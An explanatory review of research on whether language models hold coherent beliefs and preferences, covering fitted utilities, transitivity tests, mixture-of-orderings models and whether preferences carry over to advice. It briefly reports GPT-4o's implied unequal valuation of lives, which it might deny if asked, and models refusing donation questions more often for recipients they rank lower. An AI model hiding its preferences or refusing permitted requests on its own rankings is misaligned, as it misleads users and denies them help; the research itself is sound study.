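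Each of nine models answered 16 prompts about every case. In three, the model estimated how likely the event was, once as a number and twice by multiple choice. In one, it made a decision without stated terms, such as whether to screen the patient. In the other 12, it made decisions on stated terms, in three framings with equivalent versions. For example, the model might be told that it should screen anyone whose probability of disease is at least 20%, that missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy person, or that a bet on the disease wins four points or loses one. All three call for the same choice, because the expected gain and loss are equal at a probability of 20% (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1).

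Smolin and Wilder then looked for one number per case, z, that would account for all 16 answers. Such a number always exists if the answers can depend on z in any way at all. For example, if all 16 answers were yes or no, writing 1 for yes and 0 for no would give a string such as 1011001110001011, which can be read as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. The rule "answer prompt j with digit j" would then recover every answer from that number, even if the answers came from coin tosses.

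They therefore required the chance of choosing an action to rise steadily with z. For decisions with two options, the curve is

ln(odds of the action) = α + β × ln(z/(1 − z)), with β above zero

Each prompt has its own α and β. If β = 2 and α = ln 16 for a screening prompt, the odds of screening are 16 × (z/(1 − z))². The model then screens 16% of the time at z = 0.1, 50% at z = 0.2 and 94% at z = 0.5. Its threshold is therefore 0.2, and a larger β would make the screening rate rise more steeply around it. Smolin and Wilder also required the model's stated numerical probabilities to average z, which puts z on the scale of a probability.

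They fitted the curves on one set of cases and made predictions on another. For each new case, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers. For highly capable models, these predictions ranked most cases correctly and accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variance in the answers. Adding a second number per case or allowing more flexible curves hardly improved the predictions.

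This evidence differs from a reliable average because every answer that Smolin and Wilder predicted was a single sample, so averaging cannot have created the regularity in those answers. The predictions also did not depend on pooling many answers to find z. In the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance that all the other answers gave together. For example, if all the other answers together ranked cases correctly 90% of the time and the stated probability alone did so 87% of the time, the share above the 50% chance level would be 0.37/0.40, or about 93%. One answer could not have recovered so much of the signal if the signal were as weak as in the Spearman-Brown example, where it takes dozens of answers to emerge.

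Smolin and Wilder also predicted answers to kinds of prompts they had not used in fitting. They fitted the curves on two of the three framings and predicted the third, did the same with the three domains, and then changed both framing and domain at once. For this they used one common curve, which depended on how far z lay above or below the threshold implied by the instructions. For the most capable models, the predictions still accounted for about 60% to 80% of the variance. The trick with binary digits would fail here because it provides no rule for prompts not used in fitting.

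Less capable models did worse, especially when the framing or domain was new. Their chance of choosing an action rose with z, but only weakly and noisily. They also treated equivalent framings differently, and often acted only at a higher z when the action was described as a bet. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have degrees of belief too, but don't consistently convert them into numbers and choices. The strongest model they examined for this effect, GPT-5.6 Terra, acted close to the thresholds in its instructions, whatever the framing.

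### Why two doctors could pass the same test

All 16 prompts about a patient contain the same profile, and that alone could make the answers agree. Suppose one doctor reads 500 profiles and estimates each patient's probability of kidney disease, while another doctor, who has never met the first, decides which of those patients to screen. Both know that age, diabetes and high blood pressure raise the risk, so the first doctor's probabilities will predict the second doctor's decisions. A single number per patient could summarise both doctors' answers, even though the answers come from two separate minds.

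The agreement could be very high. Suppose the evidence in the profiles accounts for a variance of 9 in each doctor's judgments, and each doctor's personal opinions add an independent variance of 1. Their judgments then correlate at 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. If the patients were more alike, so that the evidence contributed a variance of only 1, the correlation would fall to 0.5, even though the doctors' personal opinions differed no more than before. As with Robinson's states and residents, a strong correlation between cases need not hold within any one of them.

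Several of Smolin and Wilder's results bear on this objection, but none removes it. Accurate predictions for new framings show that a model applies thresholds sensibly, but two competent doctors would do that too. The match between the thresholds in the instructions and those in the strongest model's decisions is a little more informative. It rules out two doctors who rank patients alike but assign different levels of risk, with one writing 10% where the other acts as if the risk were 30%, but it doesn't rule out two who are both well calibrated.

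Adding a second number did not improve the predictions. If a model gave more weight to age when deciding than when stating a probability, one number per patient should not have been enough. A model therefore seems to weigh the evidence in much the same way under different prompts, as different doctors from the same medical school might.

Yamin and colleagues' first condition should be better at detecting two doctors, one who states the probabilities and another who makes the decisions. If the second doctor noticed signs of illness that the first had missed, the decisions would contain information that the probabilities lacked. In Smolin and Wilder's version of this test, violations were small in highly capable models, below 5% on their relative scale. But they had inferred z from all 16 answers, including the decision they were testing, so z already contained some of that decision's information.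 Every model failed the original version, which uses only the stated probability.

The most direct approach is to compare answers about the same case. Smolin and Wilder found that these answers generally predicted one another better when they followed the same reasoning text than when they followed different ones, though a shared text also gives the answers shared evidence.

A defender could reply that the objection asks too much. A doctor's belief about a patient also summarizes the evidence, so we should expect the evidence to explain the answers. That is fair, but a belief belongs to someone. If any competent reader of the profile could give the summary that predicts a model's decisions, the predictions are no reason to attribute it to that model in particular.

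### Using another model's answers as a control

Smolin and Wilder report results only for predicting a model's decisions from its own probabilities. To separate a model's own belief from the shared evidence, a researcher could try to predict one model's decisions from another model's probabilities. Cases where the two models disagree would be the most useful. Suppose model A gives some patients a 10% probability of kidney disease, model B gives them 30%, and the instructions set the screening threshold at 20%. If A declines to screen these patients and B screens them, each model's decisions follow its own estimate, and evidence common to both cannot explain the difference. If B's estimates predict A's decisions as well as A's own do, shared evidence is enough to explain the decisions.

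Research on whether models can report on themselves shows that the choice of the second model matters. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models trained to predict their own behaviour did so more accurately than other models trained on the same behaviour. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that this advantage could exist only because a model resembles itself more than any other model. They compared 21 open-weight models, some of which differed only in the random seed used for training. For pairs of sentences, they measured which sentence a model was more likely to write and which it called grammatical when asked. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of its near-copies.

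Song and colleagues conclude that the models have no special access to themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a more favourable reading of such results. It attributes a model's advantage in predicting itself to its own store of learned concepts, without supposing that the model is aware of how it works. Either way, a belief doesn't require introspection, and two near-copies could hold the same belief, as two people can. So if a near-copy's probabilities predicted a model's decisions as well as the model's own do, that would be only weak evidence against belief. The same result with an unrelated model of similar ability would be much stronger evidence.

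Another option is to leave out the second model and predict the decisions directly from the patient's profile. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) used this kind of control on tests of self-report and found that a simple linear predictor, given only a representation of the input, matched the models' own performance. This control is too strict on its own. A sincere doctor's belief also depends on the profile, so knowing the belief would not improve a good enough predictor based on the profile. But if a simple formula applied to the profile predicted the decisions as well as z, there would be little practical reason to speak of a belief.

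A related experiment suggests that comparing models might support the idea of an underlying belief. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease and explain their answers. Other models then predicted the first model's answers about similar patients, with and without the explanation. Across 18 models, the explanations eliminated 11% to 37% of the prediction errors. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Both explanations concerned the same patient and answer, so shared evidence cannot account for the difference.

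This result is limited evidence for a single underlying belief. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every model that used them to make a prediction, and Mayne and colleagues tested explanations rather than probabilities or bets. A researcher could easily make the comparison missing from Smolin and Wilder's study by exchanging probabilities between their nine models. All nine answered the same prompts about the same cases, so this would not require collecting new answers.

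## Fitting one utility function to many choices

Smolin and Wilder looked for one number per case that would explain a model's probabilities, decisions and bets. Researchers who study preferences similarly look for a number for each outcome, called its utility, that would explain which outcomes a model picks. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted utilities to the choices of 23 models and concluded that the models had developed value systems. But the fit combines thousands of separate samples, so one set of utilities might fit the samples as a whole without describing individual answers.

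### From forced choices to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, or global poverty falling by 10%. Each prompt gave two of them and asked which the model would prefer, with "A" and "B" as the only permitted answers. The researchers then

1. asked each question ten times at temperature 1;
2. swapped the two outcomes and asked again;
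3. computed the win rate, which is the share of all these answers that picked one outcome over the other;
4. found the utilities that best reproduced the win rates.

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about, so a program chose a subset. It started with random pairs and fitted the utilities, then mostly chose pairs whose outcomes had similar utilities and few earlier comparisons.

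The fit relies on a model of choice that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. In a Thurstonian model, an outcome has no fixed utility. Each time it comes up, its utility is a fresh draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the chooser picks the outcome with the higher draw. The probability of picking x over y is therefore

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If a kayak has a mean of 1.0, a cloud storage account has a mean of 0.4 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model picks the kayak with probability Φ(0.6), or 73%. If both variances are 2, the probability falls to Φ(0.3), or 62%. A good fit is informative because it is economical. With only two outcomes, some pair of utilities would match any win rate, but with 500 outcomes, 1,000 numbers have to account for the win rates of up to 124,750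 pairs.

### The evidence for coherent values

The fitted utilities predicted choices that Mazeika and colleagues had left out of the fit, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models. The researchers also sampled sets of three outcomes and computed the probability of a cycle like the earlier one with tea, coffee and water. This probability was below 1% in the largest models. It would be 25% if each choice were made by a coin toss, because two of the eight possible results are cycles. Larger models were also more decisive, and reversing the order of the options changed their choices less often.

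Lotteries provided a stricter test because choices between them depend on the distances between utilities as well as their order. If a model values a 50% chance of $100 at its expected utility, the utility of that lottery should be halfway between the utilities of $100 and of nothing. Fitted utilities followed this rule more closely in more capable models. Mazeika and colleagues also found traces of the utilities inside the models. In larger models, a linear predictor trained on the model's internal representation of single outcomes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did.

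"Utility Engineering" infers that the models have values in a meaningful sense and do not merely repeat opinions. Some of these values are disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny this preference if asked outright. No single answer contains this exchange rate, which comes entirely from the utility function fitted to the model's choices.

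The best evidence against the worry about averaging is that the larger models are decisive. If a model picks one outcome over another in 98% of samples, at most 2% of its samples can show the opposite preference. So when a model is this decisive about almost every pair, the fitted ordering also describes almost every individual answer. The worry still applies to pairs where a model's answers are more evenly split, and the accuracy scores are of little help there. They measure only whether the fit predicts the more common choice, so a pair that splits 51 to 49 counts the same as one that splits 99 to 1.

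Some even splits come from averaging over the two orders in which the options are presented. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first, so each option had a win rate of 50%. In both orders, it chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models answer "A" every time to express indifference, and they show that averaging over orders improves the fit for many models. But a model that slightly preferred the car and had a stronger bias towards answering "A" would give the same answers. Averaging would improve the fit in that case too, by removing the bias, but the 50% win rate would hide the slight preference for the car.

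A good fit also doesn't show whose values the utilities represent. Mazeika and colleagues instructed a model to answer as various politicians and fitted utilities to each role. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, but those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. The same weights can therefore yield quite different utilities depending on the prompt. The utilities fitted without a role may describe the assistant that the model plays by default.

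### What one score per outcome implies

Mazeika and colleagues' model assumes that an outcome's utility is drawn from the same bell curve whatever the outcome is compared with, that the draws for two outcomes are independent, and that every sample uses the same set of curves. Many simpler models also assume that the noise is identically distributed, so every outcome's utility varies by the same amount. One is the Bradley-Terry model, which uses the logistic rule that turned a 70% win rate into a utility difference of 0.85.

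Every model with one score per item and independent, identically distributed noise obeys a condition called strong stochastic transitivity:

if P(A over B) ≥ ½ and P(B over C) ≥ ½,
then P(A over C) ≥ the larger of P(A over B) and P(B over C).

To see why, write u for an item's score and ε for its noise. The chooser picks x over y when u(x) + ε(x) is greater than u(y) + ε(y), or equivalently when

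ε(y) − ε(x) < u(x) − u(y).

Since the noise has the same distribution for all items, the left side has the same distribution for every pair, symmetric around zero. The probability of picking x over y therefore depends only on the gap u(x) − u(y). It is one half when the gap is zero and rises as the gap grows. If A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, neither gap is negative. The gap between A and C is the sum of these two gaps, so it is at least as large as either. A must therefore beat C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C.

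An experiment on snacks shows what a violation looks like. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, reports that people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires them to choose KitKat over fruit snacks at least 84% of the time, but they did so only 61% of the time. Si points out that a crowd whose members all have fixed, transitive preferences could produce exactly these figures:

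| Share of people | Favourite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat | M&M's | Fruit snacks |
| 3% | KitKat | Fruit snacks | M&M's |
| 23% | Fruit snacks | KitKat | M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit snacks | M&M's | KitKat |

A single ordering can also fail the test if some items have noisier utilities than others, as Mazeika and colleagues' model allows. If A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 8.5, then A beats B 84% of the time and B beats C 63% of the time, but A beats C only 75% of the time because C's utility varies so much. According to Si, models of this kind only have to satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity, under which P(A over C) must exceed the smaller of the other two probabilities unless all three are equal. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) cites a proof of the converse, that any choices meeting the moderate condition fit some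 model in which the gap in utility is divided by a distance between the two items.

Failing the strong test therefore doesn't refute the model in *Utility Engineering*, but a cycle of majorities would, if it were too large to be a sampling accident. In that model, x is chosen over y more than half the time exactly when x has the higher mean utility, regardless of the variances, and means cannot form a cycle.

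### Orderings that the win rates hide

In the 18th century, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that voters with transitive preferences can produce a cycle of majorities. The same can happen with samples. Let a third of a model's samples follow each of these orderings:

| Ordering | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | yes | yes | no |
| B, C, A | no | yes | yes |
| C, A, B | yes | no | yes |
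| Win rate | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Each sample's ranking is transitive, but most samples rank A above B, most rank B above C, and most rank C above A. As with List and Pettit's judges, the contradiction appears only when the individual judgments are combined. Since each item wins half its comparisons, a Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same utility and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. A researcher might then report that the model is indifferent, even though every sample ranks one item first.

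Economists use "random utility model" for any probability distribution over orderings, which includes this example. Other researchers use the term only for models that give each item one score and add independent, identically distributed noise. The narrower definition implies strong stochastic transitivity, but the broader one does not.

A mixture of orderings can produce only some sets of win rates. In a transitive ordering, one or two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" are true, so the three win rates must add up to between 1 and 2. Condorcet's example reaches the upper limit. Si gives a case that no mixture can explain, in which A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time and A beats C 60% of the time. C then beats A 40% of the time, so the three rates add up to 2.2.

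The opposite problem is a mixture that looks like a single ordering. If 70% of samples follow the ordering A, B, C and 30% follow C, B, A, then A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 70% of the time. These rates pass the test for strong stochastic transitivity, and a utility function that ranks A first and C last correctly predicts every majority. But nearly a third of the samples have exactly the opposite preferences. At least two other models would produce the same win rates:

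- a single ordering A, B, C that decides 40% of the choices, with a coin toss deciding the rest (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7);
- a mixture in which half the samples follow A, B, C and a tenth follow each of the other five possible orderings.

Failing the test therefore counts against a single ordering with equal noise, but passing it does not establish one. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need several choices from the same sample. With two opposed orderings, a sample that picked B over A would always pick C over B as well, whereas with coin tosses it would do so only 30% of the time. Experiments that collect one choice per sample cannot detect this difference, and if a researcher asks for several choices in one context, the model may make its later answers consistent with its earlier ones.

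### Tests for cycles and for mixtures

Psychologists have used both kinds of test on people's variable choices. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) describe two established criteria for transitivity in a commentary on Kalenscher and colleagues' *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*. One is the absence of majority cycles, and the other is consistency with a mixture of transitive orderings. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applied the mixture criterion to people choosing between five items.

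Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, applied both criteria to 20 open-weight models. The models chose between gambles, such as a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 and an 8 in 24 chance of $4.75, taken from experiments designed to reveal cycles in people's choices. Each model faced 30 tests, made up of five sets of gambles written in six formats each. The researchers computed win rates from first-token probabilities and averaged them over both orders of the gambles.

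Between 9 and 30 of each model's tests were free of majority cycles. Assistant models passed this test 24.4 times on average and base models 19.9 times, while base models did better on the mixture test, with 28.5 passes against 24.9. Win rates near 50% pass the mixture test easily, so a good score can be misleading. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0, which pushes every win rate towards 50%, increased the average number of passes from 25.2 to 28.1. The researchers do not take this as a sign that the preferences became more coherent. Gemma 3 27B passed the mixture test only about five or six times in 30, so even a mixture of several orderings cannot explain most of its results.

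Some cycles may come from a single rule. A person might first compare two gambles' chances of winning, then choose the larger prize if the chances are close and the better chance otherwise. With the gambles in this study, that person would prefer each gamble to the next one in the series but the last gamble to the first. Of the 330 cycles that Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober found at temperature 1, 222 ran in the direction this rule predicts. A model that followed the rule in every sample would make the same choices each time, but no ranking of the gambles would fit them.

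### A direct challenge to the single ordering

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested whether seven open-weight models had one ordering or several. Each of the four tasks used 50 items. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people to sacrifice in a runaway-car dilemma, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The researchers presented every pair in both orders and with four versions of the instructions, and labelled the items with random letters.

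For each set of three items, they measured how far the win rate of the first over the third fell short of what strong stochastic transitivity requires. Sampling noise alone would produce some shortfall, so they estimated how much by fitting a rising curve that predicts a pair's win rate from the difference between the two items' overall win rates, then simulating 1,000 data sets from it. The observed shortfall was larger than noise could explain in nearly all combinations of model and task. It remained when they analysed each version of the instructions and each order separately, so pooling different prompts did not cause it.

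The size of the effect varied widely across these separate analyses. The typical excess over noise was 0.092, or about nine percentage points of win rate, for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, but 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. The control for labels also has a weakness. In the algorithm as Chawla and colleagues write it, each pair keeps the same two letters in every prompt, so a model's bias toward one letter could distort that pair's win rate and add to the shortfall.

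### The mixture model

Chawla and colleagues propose that the models' choices come from several orderings, each transitive. In their mixture model, a sample first picks component k with probability πₖ. It then either tosses a coin, with probability αₖ, or follows that component's scores θ:

P(x over y) = Σ πₖ × [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) × s(θₖₓ − θₖᵧ)], summing over k,

where s is the logistic function, s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). They allowed up to five components and reported an effective number, which they computed from the weights πₖ in the same way as Graham and colleagues computed the effective number of positions. Weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, for example, give an effective number of about 2.6.

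| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |

An asterisk marks a fit that did not settle reliably. A single ordering was enough, or nearly enough, in nine of the 28 cases. On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B had one ordering, which favored saving children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. Human answers to the same dilemmas split into three components. The largest, with a weight of 59%, resembled Gemma 4's ordering, while the second, at 26%, favored saving doctors and executives over children and pregnant women. Averaging the human answers would have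 hidden this disagreement.

On factual questions, a second ordering is more likely to be a mistake than a second set of values. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. Two of the components fitted to DeepSeek-R1's answers, with a combined weight of 41%, ranked it third among the 50 cities, and the largest component ranked it 41st. Chawla and colleagues describe this as structured confusion about particular items.

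A model with more components can always fit the same data better, so the researchers also tested how well the models predicted data left out of the fitting. They repeatedly left out all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the models to the rest and predicted the missing win rates. In most cases the mixture predicted at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry ordering, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas. This is better evidence for the mixture than the failures of strong stochastic transitivity, because a bias toward one letter might distort a pair's win rate but would hardly help to predict the win rate of a pair with other letters.

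The gains in prediction were small or absent on jokes and city populations. Chawla and colleagues say that the models had close to one ordering on these tasks, but they also estimate an effective number of 4.9 for OLMo 3 on city populations and 3.1 for Gemma 4 on jokes. The prediction results therefore give little support to these high estimates.

### Comparing models by their averages

If models contain several orderings, comparing their average preferences can be misleading. For example, one model might follow the ordering A, B, C in 70% of samples and C, B, A in the rest, while another follows them in the opposite proportions. Their average rankings would be opposites, although both models contain the same two orderings. Two models with the same average ranking can also contain different orderings.

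Chawla and colleagues found similar patterns in the moral dilemmas. Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B had similar average rankings, but some of their components disagreed. DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B had dissimilar average rankings but shared some similar components. Other pairs, such as Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 20B, matched on both averages and components, and some matched on neither. Two models with similar average preferences may therefore give quite different advice to a user who asks for one answer.

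### How far the mixture evidence goes

The mixture model doesn't explain all the failures that motivated it. On half-lives, OLMo 3's typical excess over noise was 0.077, among the larger ones, but the fitted mixture contained only one ordering. The same happened with Gemma 4 on the moral dilemmas, where the excess was 0.033. Something other than a mixture of orderings must have caused these two failures, and it may have contributed to the others.

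Another problem is that Chawla and colleagues used Bradley-Terry models for the comparison, which give every item the same amount of noise. Their test of predictions did not include Mazeika and colleagues' model, which gives each outcome its own variance. A single ordering with some unusually noisy items might predict the missing pairs as well as several orderings do. Fitting Mazeika and colleagues' model to the same data would be a simple way to check.

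The highest counts are the least certain. Chawla and colleagues tested their method on artificial data from known mixtures and found that it recovered up to four components well but did worse with five, especially when the components were similar. Two of the estimates in the table are 4.9, almost the maximum the method allowed. The artificial data also came from the mixture model itself, so the tests do not show what count the method would produce if a language model's choices came from some other process.

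Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out correlated noise. If a sample's reasoning begins with the importance of age, the scores of all the children may rise together, even though the model has one average score per person. Noise that follows a bell curve and is correlated in this way can violate strong stochastic transitivity, but it cannot produce a cycle of majorities. Chawla and colleagues report such a cycle, in which GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. The frequency of these cycles in each model would show how much of the evidence correlated noise could explain.

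Nobody has yet confirmed the components independently, and Chawla and colleagues claim only that models behave as if they had several orderings. They suggest looking for the components in the models' reasoning texts or internal activations. For example, if GPT-OSS has one ordering that protects the vulnerable and another that protects people of high status, a reader should be able to tell from the reasoning in a sample which ordering its choice will follow.

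## Whether fitted preferences carry over to new choices and to action

A utility function fitted to a model's choices summarises those choices. It becomes evidence of a goal when it also predicts choices and actions that were not used to fit it. Someone who wants to protect pandas will favour them on a questionnaire, recommend panda charities, and perhaps work harder when the proceeds go to one. A habit of picking whichever option mentions pandas would produce the same questionnaire answers but not the other behaviour.

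Mazeika and colleagues' fitted utilities predicted choices left out of the fit, but those choices used the same outcomes and wording, so a habit of answering such questions in a certain way would have made them predictable too. Later experiments moved further from the original questions by adding a neutral answer, improving one of the options, asking the models to state sums of money, or giving them tasks.

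### When "no preference" is an option

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) re-examined GPT-4o's apparent exchange rates between lives by asking it to compare lives from the same 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale, which made the model lean one way, it favoured some countries over others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose the middle in every comparison, so all 11 countries scored the same.

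Indifference would explain both results, but developers also train assistants to be even-handed on sensitive subjects, so a model might give the neutral answer while still leaning towards some countries. A test with unequal numbers could separate these explanations. For example, GPT-4o could choose to save five Americans, save one Japanese person, or state no preference. If it valued one Japanese life as much as ten American ones, it should save the Japanese person. If it valued all lives equally, it should save the five Americans, and if it avoided such comparisons, it should state no preference. For now, the result favours reading the exchange rates as a description of what GPT-4o does when forced to choose.

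Smaller changes to the questions also mattered. Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 survey questions at temperature 0, then reversed the order of the answer options or asked for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the responses often moved by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of people's average answers across countries. Averaging over several versions would reduce such shifts, but the result would depend on which versions the researcher included.

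### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list. For each outcome, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions that differed in a single feature. Together with the original, these formed a ladder of seven steps. A ladder about owning a generator, for instance, might run from one that rarely starts to one that never fails. The researchers kept the 100 ladders that passed their checks, including whether GPT-5.5 ranked the steps in the intended order.

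Each model then chose between every step and each of the same 30 comparison statements, 20 times per pair, with the order of the options reversed half the time. One ladder and one statement give a curve of seven win rates, which should never fall as the option improves. For example, win rates of 10%, 25%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 80% and 90% pass, but if the fifth were 45%, the whole curve would fail. Each model's score is the share of its 3,000 curves that pass.

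The average score across 16 model configurations was 59.5%. Six models ran both with and without reasoning:

| Model | Curves that never fall, without reasoning | With reasoning | Curves with a significant trend, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
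| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning greatly raised the GPT-5.4 models' scores, raised two others' slightly and lowered GLM-4.5's. Model size had no consistent effect. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, which conflicts with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models are more coherent.

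A single small dip is enough to fail a whole curve. Each curve has six upward steps. If each step had an independent 8% chance of going the wrong way, only 0.92⁶ ≈ 61% of curves would pass, so a score near 60% is compatible with more than nine in ten steps going the right way. In an extreme case, only 10.1% of curves passed for the base version of GLM-4.5, although curves that moved steadily in one direction fitted its win rates almost perfectly (R² = 0.964). Its win rates were calculated from the probabilities it assigned to each answer, so even a dip too small to show up in 20 answers would fail a curve.

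Ajayi and colleagues reply that the models clearly detect the improvements. When choosing between two steps of the same ladder, the models picked the better one 97% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 without reasoning did so 99% of the time, yet in more than half of its curves, an improved option did worse against an outside statement than a poorer version had. A step's position on the ladder also helped predict choices left out of the analysis. On a scale where guessing scores 50%, the predictions scored 92%, compared with 66% after the researchers shuffled the positions.

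The measure can also be too lenient. A curve that stays at 0% or 100% never falls, so a model passes if it ignores the ladder. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score and notably flat average curves. In all six models in the table, reasoning reduced the share of curves with a significant trend, so some of the improvement in scores may come from flatter curves. A flat curve can be reasonable, since no improvement to a generator should make it preferable to the end of world poverty.

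The ladder results suggest that models' choices follow a common direction across new outcomes but not an exact ordering. A single utility function with random noise would also produce some dips where neighbouring steps are nearly equal. Simulating such a chooser, as Chawla and colleagues did for their own test, would show how many dips noise alone could explain. When models answered without reasoning, the average score was 68% on the four ladders about life and species and 38% on the three about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text, but the differences between subjects are less certain because they rest on so few ladders.

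### Pricing the same thing in two ways

Some recommendation systems ask a language model how much a user would pay for various items, then fit a utility function to the answers. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether any such function could reproduce the answers of six models. They described a user's priorities and asked the model the most this user would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. In separate prompts, they showed the model two offers with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them.

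A single utility function links the most a user would pay for each option to the price increase that would make the user indifferent between them. Suppose a model says that the user would pay up to $400 for one flight and $460 for another, and the tickets cost $300 and $320. The first flight is worth $100 more than its price and the second $140 more, so the second ticket's price could rise by $40 before the user became indifferent. If the model says $70 when asked directly for this increase, its answers disagree by $30, or about 10% of the average ticket price.

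Ford and colleagues averaged 15 answers to each question and allowed for the remaining noise. They divided the questions into nine groups, one for each combination of a subject and a user, and looked for the dollar values that best fitted each group. For five models, no set of values was consistent with the answers in any of the nine groups. For Qwen 3.6 27B, this was true in four groups. Qwen's typical errors were among the largest, so it probably failed less often because noisier answers make inconsistency harder to detect.

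The typical error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, but 19% to 45% for hotels. In 2% to 13% of the comparisons, depending on the model, the two kinds of question clearly favoured different offers. These results rule out a single exact utility function, although one function is a fair approximation for flights and apartments. They are only indirect evidence about a model's own goals, because the questions were about what somebody else would pay. Ford and colleagues note that people's stated willingness to pay depends on how a question is framed, and they had no human answers to compare with the models'.

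### Advice and refusals

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five frontier models choose between 72 possible recipients of donations, two at a time, and ranked the recipients by these choices. To test whether the preferences carried over to advice, they used separate prompts in which a simulated user asked which of two recipients to give money to. The two sets of rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98, depending on the model. The preferences also predicted how the models would divide $100,000 among 36 of the recipients, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.91.

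Donation advice is still close to the original question. If a model has learned from its training text that a charity is well regarded, it may name that charity in both cases even if it has no preference about who gets the money. Refusals differ more from the original question, because a model that refuses picks neither recipient. All five models refused more often when a question involved recipients they ranked lower, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83, although nobody had told them to act on their preferences.

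These findings suggest that the rankings describe a real tendency that affects users. However, each recipient's score pools hundreds of answers, so the correlations are weaker evidence about any single conversation.

### Preferred outcomes as rewards for good work

A preference might also affect how well a model works. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, using the same kind of method as Mazeika and colleagues. The outcomes were political policies and numbers of lives saved, grouped by nationality, religion or animal species. On average, the utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit.

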